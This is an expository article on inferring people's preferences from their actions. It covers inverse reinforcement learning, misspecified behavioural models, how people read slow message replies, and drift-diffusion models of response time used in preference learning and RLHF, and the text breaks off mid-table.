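# Inferring what people want from what they do when the observer misunderstands people

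## How preferences are inferred from actions, and where the model of the person comes in

Preference inference means working out what someone wants from what they do. Economists use it to estimate how much shoppers value a product from records of purchases, psychologists study how people infer one another's preferences, and engineers build it into software that adapts to its users. None of them can observe a preference directly. Someone who sees a colleague take the stairs can't see whether the colleague wanted exercise or wanted to avoid someone in the lift.

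To infer preferences from actions, an observer needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how a person's preferences, beliefs and circumstances produce their actions. In daily life, people rarely state the model they are using. Someone who concludes that a friend likes Thai food because the friend ordered it has assumed that the friend could have ordered something else, knew what was on the menu and orders what they like. If one of these assumptions is false, the conclusion may be false too, even though the observer saw the order correctly.

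### Running a model of choice backwards

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the inference an exact form. Let R stand for a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number to represent how much the person wants it, and let a stand for the action. Then:

P(R | a) ∝ P(a | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to R before seeing the action. P(a | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function R would take action a. P(R | a) is the posterior, the probability the observer assigns to R after seeing the action. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate R, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. With several independent actions, the observer multiplies their likelihoods together.

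The behavioural model is the term P(a | R). It cannot be estimated from records of behaviour alone, because they contain the actions but not the reward function. Two observers with the same prior who watch the same action will therefore disagree about what the person wants if they disagree about how wants lead to actions.

People seem to reason about each other in roughly this way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a figure moving through a maze and asked which of three marked goals it was heading for. They compared the answers with those of several models that infer the goal by running planning in reverse. The best model, in which the figure tends to take short routes and sometimes changes its goal, correlated at 0.97 with the average ratings. A model that allowed only a single fixed goal reached 0.82, and could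 account for detours only as noise. But a crude rule, that the goal is whatever the figure last moved towards, reached 0.96, so the best model's score is less impressive than it looks. The crude rule failed mainly on a small set of trials in which the earlier path mattered. In those trials, people rated a goal as less likely if the figure had walked past a gap that would have let it reach that goal sooner.

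The options a person turns down also matter. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp had students sort 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for one particular sweet. Taking that sweet alone over a bag of four others is strong evidence, while taking a bag of four that includes it is weak evidence, because almost anyone would prefer four sweets to one. The students' average rankings were close to those of a model that uses Bayes' rule to infer preferences from choices. The fit was looser when electric shocks replaced the sweets, and some participants relied on simpler cues. The match between people and the model is still close enough that a wrong assumption about how others choose should mislead a person much as it misleads a program.

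### Inverse reinforcement learning and its standard models

In machine learning, this task is called inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function, and the program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), for behaviour that is already optimal. The methods have since been applied to very large datasets. Rawat and Rust, in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describe a system that learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, including how people trade distance against traffic and scenery. The system improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

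Most of this work uses one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat as the standard set:

- Under optimality, the person always takes an action with the highest long-run value.
- Under Boltzmann rationality, the person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value.
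- Under maximum causal entropy, the person pursues reward while keeping their choices as random as the lost reward allows, which favours plans that survive a slip, such as a direct train over a slightly faster route with connections to miss.

Strict optimality is brittle. If a person slips once, the likelihood of that action under their true reward function is zero, and the observer must rule out the correct answer. Boltzmann rationality avoids this by giving every option some chance:

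P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / [sum over all options b of exp(β × V(b))]

V(a) is the value of option a to the person, including whatever it leads to later. The number β, often called the rationality coefficient, sets how noisy the person's choices are. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large, they pick the best option almost every time.

Economists arrived at the same formula from different assumptions. In their model, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person always picks the best option but weighs some things the observer cannot see, so their choices only look random from outside. An odd choice is then a sensible response to something the observer did not record, rather than a mistake as in the first account.

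Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same formula. It trains a model to produce outputs that a learned predictor of human judgements scores highly. People compare two answers, and the predictor's scores take the place of V. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that developers typically hold β constant across all comparisons. A constant β treats every departure from a person's real preference as even, directionless noise, whereas cognitive biases push judgements in a consistent direction.

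### A worked example: tea and coffee

Suppose that a person picks tea on seven mornings out of ten and coffee on the other three. With two options, the Boltzmann formula reduces to:

log(P(tea) / P(coffee)) = β × (V(tea) − V(coffee))

The ratio of 0.7 to 0.3 is about 2.33, and its natural logarithm is about 0.85. An observer who assumes β = 1 concludes that tea is worth 0.85 units more to this person than coffee.

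The observer's conclusion from the same ten mornings depends on β. The last column of the table uses Bayes' rule for an observer who considers only two possibilities, equally likely at the start: the person values tea one unit more than coffee, or coffee one unit more than tea.

| Assumed β | Inferred advantage of tea | Posterior probability that the person prefers tea |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.39 | 73% |
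| 0.5 | 1.69 | 88% |
| 1 | 0.85 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 99.97% |

An observer who assumes the person chooses carelessly infers a strong preference and noisy choices. One who assumes the person chooses carefully infers a mild preference, and is far more certain which drink it favours. The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value. This is harmless when the only question is whether the person prefers tea or coffee, but it matters when the observer compares people. If a second person also picks tea seven times in ten, but does so half asleep, an observer who uses the same β for both will infer equally strong preferences, even though the sleepy person's may be a good deal stronger.

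In practice, researchers often don't examine the value of β. The usual form of the model sets it to 1, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and estimating it requires a calibration task in which the researcher already knows the reward. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it in simulated navigation tasks. When a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so an observer who expects great care treats a slip as strong evidence that the person wants something else. Underestimating β mostly leaves the observer less certain than they could be.

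### Misspecification and its neighbours

Tea ranks above coffee for every positive β in the table, but other mistakes about the person can reverse the inferred order. Suppose the coffee machine was broken on seven of the ten mornings, and the person, who prefers coffee, took it every time the machine worked. An observer who assumes both drinks were always available will infer a preference for tea, whatever positive β they use.

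This is misspecification, which means that the true link between preferences and actions is not among the links the observer considers possible. In Skalse and Abate's formal version, R is the person's true reward function and g is the actual link, so the observer sees the behaviour g(R). The observer assumes a link f and settles on a reward function R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). If f and g differ, the model is misspecified. In the example, g maps a preference for coffee to choosing tea seven times in ten, and f maps a preference for tea by 0.85 to the same behaviour.

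Skalse and Abate think any model of how preferences lead to behaviour will be somewhat misspecified, because a complete one would settle many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that even very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward function.

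Having too little data is a separate problem. Someone who is indifferent between the drinks would still pick tea seven or more times in about one in six ten-morning periods. At β = 1, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the advantage of tea runs from −0.5 to 2.2, which includes a preference for coffee. A thousand mornings at the same rate would narrow the interval to between 0.71 and 0.98. This improves the estimate if the model is right, but if the coffee machine keeps breaking down, the extra data only make the observer more confident about the wrong drink.

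Misspecification also differs from partial identifiability, in which several reward functions fit the behaviour equally well however much data there is. For example, values of 0.85 for tea and 0 for coffee predict the same choices as 10.85 and 10. More such cases arise when actions have later consequences. If a person receives a bonus for entering some situation and loses it (adjusted for the delay) on leaving, their best course of action does not change, so no record of that behaviour can show whether the bonus was there. Skalse and Abate show that under the standard models this ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward function is used only in the environment it was learned in, but that the function may not transfer safely to a new one. Economists often remove the ambiguity by fixing the value of one action in each situation in advance. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong,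 the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

The noise parameter β can lead to either ambiguity or misspecification, depending on how the observer treats it. An observer who leaves β open faces ambiguity, but the truth is still among the candidates. Fixing β at the wrong value makes the model misspecified and may exclude the truth.

### Why good predictions do not vouch for the preferences

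An observer often can't tell that its model of a person is wrong, because it can check predictions only against actions, and a wrong model can still predict those well. A forecast that someone will drink tea on seven mornings in ten stays accurate as long as the coffee machine breaks down at the same rate. It fails once someone repairs the machine, which is also when a correct preference would have been useful.

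In an essay for the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A program that assumes the person loves boring work predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. A program that has the right goal but gets a few details wrong about how the work serves it could easily predict less accurately, so choosing between the two on accuracy would favour the wrong preference. Steinhardt and Evans grant that finer detail might help, since people who work towards a goal tend to go about it differently from people who enjoy the task. They are doubtful because, in language modelling, simple models of word sequences had predicted better than models built on grammatical structure, which linguistic theory favoured.

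Watching people in more varied situations would expose the coffee error but would not settle every case. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of real and hypothetical circumstances, but they think it may still be false. Anyone who defines a preference as whatever a person's choices reveal will see no error here, so the argument requires that people can have preferences their habits keep them from acting on. Steinhardt and Evans mention one possible definition of a preference, what people would choose after enough reflection, but add that turning it into a workable algorithm remains hard.

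### What an observer can get wrong about a person

Steinhardt and Evans sort the errors by what the observer misunderstands. The observer may be wrong about the person's available actions, information or long-term plans, or about their lapses of memory and self-control.

- Available actions: an observer who credits a person with an option they did not have may take its absence for dislike, as with the broken coffee machine.
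- Information: a person who walks to a café that has already closed wanted a drink, but an observer who assumes they knew the opening hours will look for some other motive, such as a fondness for walks.
- Plans over time: people do many things for a payoff that falls outside the period of observation. A website's logs may show a student reading course notes every night and contain no trace of the exam.
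- Attention and memory: someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it could appear, to a program that watches only their keystrokes, to want to reset it.
- Self-control: a person who puts off writing a paper they care about looks indifferent to an observer who assumes that people carry out their plans on time.

Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that the list is open-ended. Even deciding what counts as an action requires a judgement about the person, since a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex may reveal nothing about what he values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds change over time to the list. Earlier methods that allow for uncertain or error-prone people still assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed, but people who are learning a task act differently as they improve.

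## A slow reply read as indifference

Someone who waits two days for a reply to a message will often infer how much the other person cares. The behavioural model behind that inference is a belief about how often people who do care reply late. Few people could put a number on that frequency, and they have little chance to check their belief because they see the delay but not its cause.

### What people conclude from a delay

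Even a fraction of a second matters in conversation, where one speaker usually starts about 200 milliseconds after the other stops. In *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022) recorded 322 ten-minute conversations among 66 American students, most of whom had never met. Each student then watched the recordings and rated how connected they had felt from moment to moment. Students felt more connected in conversations with shorter gaps and with partners who tended to answer quickly. Their partner's speed mattered more than their own.

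The link was much weaker within a single conversation. One standard deviation of extra delay was associated with 0.28 of a standard deviation less connection between conversations, but only 0.03 between half-minute stretches of the same conversation. So although conversations with shorter gaps tend to be better, a few slow answers are weak evidence of how someone feels at that moment.

Templeton and colleagues also took clips from six of the conversations and changed only the gaps, cutting them to a fifth of their length or doubling them. The 450 listeners thought the speakers in the faster versions had enjoyed themselves more and felt more connected. Doubling the gaps lowered the ratings of enjoyment, but its effect on the ratings of connection was not statistically significant. Since the researchers edited the gaps after the conversations, the listeners were responding to changes that carried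 no information about how the speakers had felt.

Longer pauses make people sound less honest. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) reports 14 experiments with 7,565 participants. In one, 1,133 people heard speakers say that they had liked a friend's cake, or deny that they had stolen money from their employer. The recorded answers were the same each time, but the silence before them varied up to ten seconds. A two-second pause lowered the answer's rated sincerity by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale and a five-second pause by 0.8, but longer pauses made almost no further difference. In a staged police interrogation, participants judged suspects guilty 40 per cent of the time when the suspects denied the theft at once, and 73 per cent when the suspects paused for about five seconds first. Participants thought speakers used the pause to hold back the truth or make something up.

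People were more lenient about a pause when they could think of an innocent explanation for it. Ziano and Wang described a man who denies stealing some sweets, either at once or after ten seconds. The pause lowered his sincerity rating by 1.6 points if the theft had happened that day, but by only 0.5 points if it had happened ten years earlier, presumably because anyone might need time to remember. The smaller drop was not statistically significant. For a murder ten years earlier, the drop was still 0.8 points, since a murderer should not need time to remember his crime.

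Wang and Ziano (2022) report in *Faster Responders are Perceived as more Extraverted* that people who answer at once also seem more extraverted than people who pause. But a four-second pause counts for less if the person is busy with another task, according to PsyPost's *People who are slower to respond to questions*. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) found in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* that a delay lowers people's trust in a computer's forecast but not in a person's.

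So people can allow for innocent causes of delay, but only if they know about them. Telling people to disregard speed only partly works. When Ziano and Wang gave that instruction to participants in another interrogation experiment, guilty verdicts for slow suspects fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while those for fast suspects stayed at about a third.

People have more room for strategy when they text, and waiting longer to send a message does not always make a worse impression. In *How the timing of texting triggers romantic interest after the first date*, Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues (2025) asked 543 people to imagine a first date after which the other person texted immediately, the next morning or two days later. The table gives the participants' average answers on nine-point scales.

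| | Immediately | Next morning | After two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much the other person seems to like them | 6.54 | 6.10 | 4.86 |
| How needy the other person seems | 6.02 | 5.05 | 4.05 |
| How reliable the other person seems | 5.48 | 5.56 | 4.62 |
| Their own interest in a relationship | 5.80 | 6.15 | 5.50 |
| Their own motivation to get in touch again | 6.80 | 6.86 | 6.12 |

Participants are most interested in a relationship when the other person texts the next morning, and less interested when the text comes earlier or later. The later the text comes, the less interested they think the other person is. Waiting overnight can therefore make someone slightly more attractive while also making them seem less keen. This counts against the advice to text at once, but supports the idea that people read delay as a lack of interest.

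The curve was clear only among women, and men's answers varied much less with timing. The scenario also left out the content of the message, from which a recipient in real dating could learn a good deal about the sender's interest.

### A delay the other person did not cause

Some people who answer slowly really are bored or lying, so an observer who thinks so may be right. In telephone calls, researchers can separate the delay from the person. *Why are you so slow?* (Schoenenberg et al., 2014) reports two experiments that added a transmission delay of up to 1.2 seconds to calls between two or three people. Callers did not rate the quality of the connection lower, but they rated the people they were talking to as less attentive, less extraverted and less conscientious. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers add that partners also seemed less friendly. The delay was in the line,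 so the partners themselves cannot explain the lower ratings.

A delay on its own is hard to recognise as a technical fault. After a caller stops speaking, the silence lasts as long as the other person takes to answer, plus the time the sound takes to travel there and back. The callers also start talking over each other, and each thinks the other interrupted. Some of the bad impression may therefore come from these interruptions rather than the silences, but the line causes both.

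Callers who hear their own voice echo a moment later realise that the line is slow, and they rate the connection much lower than callers who hear no echo. Schoenenberg and colleagues suggest that people who know how fast a friend normally reacts are also more likely to suspect the equipment.

In Bayesian terms, a caller who hears an echo adds "the line is slow" to the explanations they consider. Without an echo, many callers never consider the slow line, so their model is misspecified and they choose only among explanations about the other person. This is a form of correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a person's attitudes from behaviour that the situation largely explains.

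### Why people reply late

People can't tell from the delay alone why a reply to a text message is late. To find out the causes, Lee, Chiang and colleagues interviewed 46 people in Taiwan about how they answer instant messages (*What makes IM users (un)responsive*, 2023). Each person also described how quickly they usually replied to 20 of their contacts. They said they answered about 64 per cent of these contacts within an hour and 96 per cent within a day, so a wait of over an hour was normal for more than a third of the contacts.

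Lee and colleagues sort the reasons into five groups: habit, personal needs, a sense of obligation, readiness to answer, and the wish to set or keep a certain pace with someone. Many of the reasons have nothing to do with lack of interest. One man would not take out his phone while tutoring children. A woman who saw her mother's messages late at night answered in the morning so her mother would not find out she was still up.

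Sometimes people replied slowly because they cared about the answer. One participant waited until she had time to put more thought into her replies to her family, and another took longer over messages to her boss to choose her words carefully. One man delayed his replies so that his friend would not feel pressured to answer quickly.

Others delayed their replies to send a signal, sometimes a false one. A woman who had just broken up with her boyfriend waited before answering him to seem indifferent, although she was longing for his messages. Another replied slowly to her boyfriend, hoping he would learn to reply faster. Templeton and colleagues call the gaps in spoken conversation an honest signal because they are too short for anyone to control. That argument does not apply to text messages, where people can choose when to answer.

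Some of the delays did come from indifference. Participants put off answering, or never answered, when a message was about "daily trivialities" or another topic that did not interest them. Lee and colleagues chose their participants for variety, so the interviews show which causes exist but not how common each one is.

Message overload affects many replies at once. Li, Zhang and Ao (2023) interviewed and surveyed more than 300 people in China about why they read messages and leave them unanswered. According to *Instant Silence*, a summary by The Loh Down on Science, the cause was the number of messages people received, not their content. A person with too many messages this week will probably reply late to most of them, including those from people they like.

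Because the causes vary so much, people look for meaning in changes of pace. *The elementary forms of digital communication*, which draws on interviews about email and texting, describes people who accept that a reply can take moments or months, yet read a sudden silence during a rapid exchange as a sign of anger. A participant in Lee and colleagues' study noticed that a friend had stopped answering and wondered whether the friend was angry. The participant thought he probably wasn't, but still planned to make him wait just as long, "kind of like a revenge", so the friend would then face a delay that did express annoyance.

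### One slow reply, then two

A hypothetical example shows how much a wrong belief about slow replies can mislead an observer. Suppose 20 of a person's 100 friends are indifferent and 80 are keen to stay in touch. Indifferent friends reply slowly 90 per cent of the time. The observer believes that keen friends reply slowly 10 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 50 per cent, because keen friends also have jobs, children and full inboxes.

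The observer writes to one of these friends and gets a slow reply. If all 100 friends had received the message, 18 of the indifferent ones would have replied slowly. The observer expects that 8 of the keen ones would have too, and concludes that the chance of indifference is 18 out of 26, or 69 per cent. In fact 40 of the keen ones would have replied slowly, so the chance is 18 out of 58, or 31 per cent, and the friend is more likely to be keen than indifferent.

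Later that week the same friend is slow again. The observer treats the two replies as independent, as if each had its own separate chance of an innocent delay, and multiplies the likelihoods:

P(indifferent | two slow replies) = (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.162 / 0.170 ≈ 95%

But suppose that keen friends are slow only in busy weeks, that half of all weeks are busy, and that a busy week delays every reply. A keen friend who is slow once will then be slow for the rest of the week. The chance of two slow replies from a keen friend is still 0.5, the same as the chance of one:

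P(indifferent | two slow replies) = (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.162 / 0.562 ≈ 29%

This is slightly lower than after the first reply. In this example, indifferent friends decide afresh each time and occasionally answer promptly, so they are a little less likely to send two slow replies in a row than one.

The table separates the observer's two mistakes. The middle column is for an observer who knows that keen friends reply slowly half the time but still treats each reply as independent.

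| Slow replies in one busy week | Assumes 10%, independent | Assumes 50%, independent | Assumes 50%, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 95% | 45% | 29% |
| 3 | 99% | 59% | 27% |

By the third slow reply, the observer in the middle column also thinks the friend is probably indifferent, despite having the right rate. Repeated evidence with a shared cause strengthens a wrong conclusion because the observer counts one busy week as two or three separate signs. If the slow replies came from different weeks, and one week's workload did not affect the next, two of them would justify the 45 per cent in the middle column.

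The telephone experiments have the same structure. The same slow line delays every reply in a call, so a caller may hear the delay dozens of times in a few minutes and take each pause as new evidence that the other person isn't paying attention.

### Overestimating what an email's sender wants

People can also infer too strong a wish from when a message is sent. An email that arrives on a Saturday may look like a request for an answer that day, even if the sender only wanted to get it off their list. *You Don't Need to Answer Right Away!* (Giurge and Bohns, 2021) reports eight experiments on this, with 4,004 participants. In the first, public employees in Spain recalled non-urgent emails they had either received or sent outside working hours. Receivers rated the sender's expectation of a quick answer at 3.64 on a seven-point scale, while senders rated their own expectation at 2.63. In a later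 experiment, people who imagined receiving a non-urgent email also rated it as more stressful than imagined senders predicted it would be.

The recipients and senders in these experiments were different people and were not describing the same emails, so part of the gap could come from senders understating their impatience. In one experiment, Giurge and Bohns also asked uninvolved observers, whose answers fell between those of the senders and recipients. They conclude that both groups may be wrong, but that recipients are more wrong.

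A one-sentence note from the sender closed most of the gap. In the last experiment, some participants imagined an email that ended by saying the matter was not urgent and could wait. With this note, recipients' estimates for emails sent after working hours fell from 3.82 to 2.97, close to the senders' 2.82. All participants had already read in the instructions that the question was not urgent, so the note seems to have helped by showing recipients that the sender thought so too. For emails sent during working hours, recipients and senders in this experiment gave almost the same answers, so there was no gap to close.

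A recipient who makes this mistake may rush to answer on Saturday night, fearing that a reply on Monday would look like indifference, even though the sender expected nothing before Monday.

### What a delay is still worth

People still have reason to pay attention to delay. The students Templeton and colleagues recorded felt more connected when the gaps were short. Ziano and Wang cite laboratory and field studies in which people took longer to answer when they were lying. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed left messages unanswered because they had no interest in them. The idea that eagerness makes people quick also has a formal version in the drift-diffusion model, where strong preferences lead to fast choices.

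In the worked example, a slow reply should raise the observer's estimate of indifference from 20 to 31 per cent. It would carry no information only if keen friends were slow as often as indifferent ones. The observer's mistake is to underestimate how often keen friends are slow and to treat each delay as independent of the last. An observer can also overestimate that rate. Someone who believes that keen friends are slow 80 per cent of the time would raise the estimate only from 20 to 22 per cent, and would go on making excuses for a friend who had lost interest.

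Correcting the rate of innocent delays also makes a quick reply stronger evidence than a slow one. At the observer's assumed rate, a slow reply is nine times as likely from an indifferent friend as from a keen one, and a quick reply is nine times as likely from a keen friend as from an indifferent one. At the true rate, which is higher, a slow reply is only 1.8 times as likely from an indifferent friend, while a quick reply is still five times as likely from a keen one. One quick reply then lowers the chance of indifference from 20 per cent to about 5.

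The relevant rate also depends on the particular friend. Lee and colleagues found that some people usually answered within minutes and others usually took more than an hour. A day's silence is more surprising from someone in the first group than from someone in the second.

Experience doesn't necessarily correct a wrong rate. With the invented numbers, the observer expects 26 slow replies from 100 friends and gets 58. The surplus should be a warning, but the observer can explain it by deciding that more of their friends are indifferent than they had thought, and go on believing that keen friends are rarely slow. If 60 of the 100 were indifferent, the observer's model would predict exactly 58 slow replies, 54 from the indifferent friends and 4 from the other 40. An observer who reasons this way will think that most of their friends don't care about them, and will be 93 per cent certain that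 the next slow reply comes from an indifferent friend.

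## A slow choice read as a weak preference by a learning algorithm

A program that learns what people want from their choices can also record how long each choice takes, with no extra effort from the user. This time can help show how strong a preference is. Someone who picks apples over oranges shows which fruit they prefer but not by how much. An online shop has this problem with nearly every product it shows, because people skip most of them. If a customer skips a lamp and a rug, the two skips look identical, but if they hesitated over the rug, they were probably closer to buying it.

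To learn from how long a person takes to choose, a program needs a model of how preference affects decision time. Researchers usually use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which people take longer to choose between options they value almost equally. A program using this model will treat a slow choice as a sign of a weak preference. That inference is often right, but it is wrong when something else slowed the person down, as happens between friends and on phone lines.

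### How the drift-diffusion model works

The model treats a choice between two options, A and B, as a running tally of evidence. The tally starts at zero, moves up when the evidence favours A and moves down when it favours B. Four quantities determine what the person chooses and how long they take:

- Drift is the average speed at which the tally moves towards the better option. It is proportional to the difference in value between the options, so it represents the strength of the preference.
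- Noise is random movement on top of the drift. Someone comparing two holidays may think of the beach at one moment and the airport queue at the next.
- The threshold is how far the tally must move, in either direction, before the person decides. Careful people have a high threshold.
- Non-decision time is the rest of the time on the clock, which people spend on things like reading the question and moving a hand to the button.

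When the preference is strong, the drift quickly moves the tally to the correct threshold, but when the options are nearly equal, the tally moves mostly because of noise and can take a long time to reach either threshold.

Let v be the drift and a the threshold, with the noise fixed at a standard level. The chance of choosing A is then:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × a × v))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with the rationality coefficient β equal to twice the threshold. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the averages over many repetitions are:

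mean choice = tanh(a × v)

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(a × v)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. The table gives the results for a threshold of 1, in arbitrary units of time.

| Strength of preference (v) | How often the person picks the preferred option | Mean choice | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no preference) | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.46 | 0.92 |
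| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.33 |

When preference strength rises from 2 to 3, choices barely change, so an observer would need hundreds of them to tell the two strengths apart. But the mean decision time falls by almost a third.

Response times can also distinguish people who make the same choices. Suppose two people each pick tea over coffee seven times in ten, but one takes 0.94 units of time on average and the other takes 0.24. According to the model, the slower person has a threshold of 1 and a preference of 0.42, while the faster person has a threshold of 0.5 and a preference of 0.85. The faster person's preference for tea is about twice as strong, but they choose less carefully.

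### What people infer from hesitation

People's inferences from hesitation are much like those derived from the drift-diffusion model. In *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021) used Bayes' rule with that model to infer a preference from a choice and its timing, then compared the results with people's judgments. In their first experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone who looked at two bowls and took an item from one after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Participants rated the strength of that person's preference from 0 (none) to 50 (strong), and their ratings fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second. About one participant in ten ignored the time and always gave the maximum.

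Participants could also use the times to predict a choice they had not seen. In another experiment, the person in the video chose A over B after three seconds and A over C after nine. The choices alone don't show whether the person prefers B or C, but the slower choice suggests a weaker preference for A over C, which makes the person more likely to choose C over B. On average, participants put the chance of that choice at 58 per cent. When the person had instead chosen B over A quickly and C over A slowly, participants put the chance that the person would choose B over C at 65 per cent. The model predicts equal confidence in the two cases, so people seem to find it easier to rank things they have seen someone choose. Participants were more confident, at 72 to 75 per cent, when the choices alone determined the order.

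Gates and colleagues then told participants whether the chooser was feeling careful or careless. Participants inferred a stronger preference from a careful person's choice, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that decision speed should affect these inferences more when the person is careful, since a careless person may decide quickly even between options they like equally. This second effect was small in an experiment with text messages and not statistically significant in two others. Participants mostly lowered their ratings for careless people by a similar amount whether the choice was fast or slow, so they adjusted for carelessness less precisely than the model does.

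The model in this study does not include non-decision time, so every second counts as deliberation. This assumption suits videos of a person staring at two bowls, but would not work if the person also had to read a page of text or answer the door.

### Inferring preferences from times alone

An observer can learn about people's preferences from their response times alone, without seeing their choices. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, give the example of Anne and Bob, who each take five seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. An observer who sees only the times can't tell whether either of them is patient. The later payment then rises to $50, which makes the decision easier for someone who was inclined to wait and harder for someone who wasn't. Bob now takes four seconds and Anne takes six. If strength of preference is the only thing that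 affects their times, Bob is the patient one.

Konovalov and Krajbich tested the idea on laboratory data about risky bets, delayed payments and dividing money with a stranger. Their simplest method takes the slowest tenth of a person's choices, finds the preference that would have made the person indifferent between the options in each one, and averages the results. These estimates had correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates from the same people's choices. A drift-diffusion model fitted to the response times, with the same threshold and non-decision time for everyone, did somewhat worse, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.57.

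Response times also helped distinguish the preferences of people who made the same choice. In one experiment, 61 people faced the same first bet, an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50, and 44 of them refused it. Those who refused faster tended to be more averse to losses over the whole experiment, with a correlation of 0.43. When people saw the same bets twice, they had also taken longer over the choices they later reversed (a median of 2.36 seconds) than over those they repeated (1.4 seconds).

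These decisions took only one to three seconds on average. The people choosing between payments were in a brain scanner and had three seconds to answer, which left little time for interruptions. At home, someone might take a phone call in the middle of an easy choice. That choice could then be among the slowest tenth, and the method would treat it as a near tie.

Konovalov and Krajbich acknowledge that complexity and stakes also affect response times, and that a slow answer may come from careful reasoning instead of indifference. Researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same slow person is well informed or has no idea.

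### Dividing choices by times

Fitting a full drift-diffusion model takes too much computation for a program that has to learn while someone is using it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, found a shortcut. If the formula for the mean choice is divided by the formula for the mean decision time, the tanh terms cancel:

v / a = mean choice / mean decision time

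Quick, consistent choices therefore indicate a strong preference. The formula gives preference strength divided by threshold, which is enough to rank one person's options as long as that person's threshold stays the same. To combine answers to different questions, Li and colleagues assume that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features and find the weights by linear regression.

They showed that response times help most when preferences are strong, because the choices are then nearly always the same. When preferences are weak, response times add little but do no harm. In simulations based on three real datasets, a program with a fixed amount of time to find each person's favourite option made fewer mistakes using choices and response times than using choices alone. A program that used only choices and concentrated on close calls did worse than both, partly because people take longest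 to answer close calls.

Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and used the fitted models to generate the choices and response times in these simulations. The simulated people therefore behaved exactly as the estimator assumes.

The shortcut requires an average time for each question, but in RLHF a person usually sees each pair of answers only once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted it to such data by training a separate predictor of how long people take over a given comparison. Errors in that predictor would normally carry over to the estimated preference, so they added a correction:

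estimate = (mean choice − (mean recorded time − predicted time) × rough strength) / predicted time

The rough strength is a first guess that can come from the choices alone. Suppose the true strength is 1 and the mean time is 0.76, but the predicted time is 0.6. Dividing 0.76 by 0.6 would put the strength at 1.27. With a rough strength of 1.1, the correction brings the estimate to 0.97, even though the predicted time and the rough strength were both wrong.

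Sawarni and colleagues proved that the error from learning with choices alone grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. In one simulation, they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 2.5, which made choices more consistent and therefore less informative. The mean squared error rose from 13.1 to 20.2 with choices alone, but only from 9.3 to 10.1 with their method. They also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of computer-generated images, but again simulated both the choices and the response times with a drift-diffusion model. None of their experiments used real response times.

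In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) wanted a program to adapt to a new person from a few examples of that person's choices, without retraining. They used transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, and supplied the examples as part of the input. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer given only choices will keep mispredicting some people, however many examples it gets. This happens because the mean choice levels off as preferences get stronger, and the network can only apply the same linear conversion to everyone. The ratio of choice to the time taken to choose does not level off, so a linear conversion works.

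The table shows how often GPT-2, an early language model trained for this task, correctly predicted the next choice. A new type of person is one whose preferences differ from those in the training data. The food choices come from 42 real people, and GPT-2 received 16 examples from each type.

| | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, familiar type of person | 92.5% | 90.5% |
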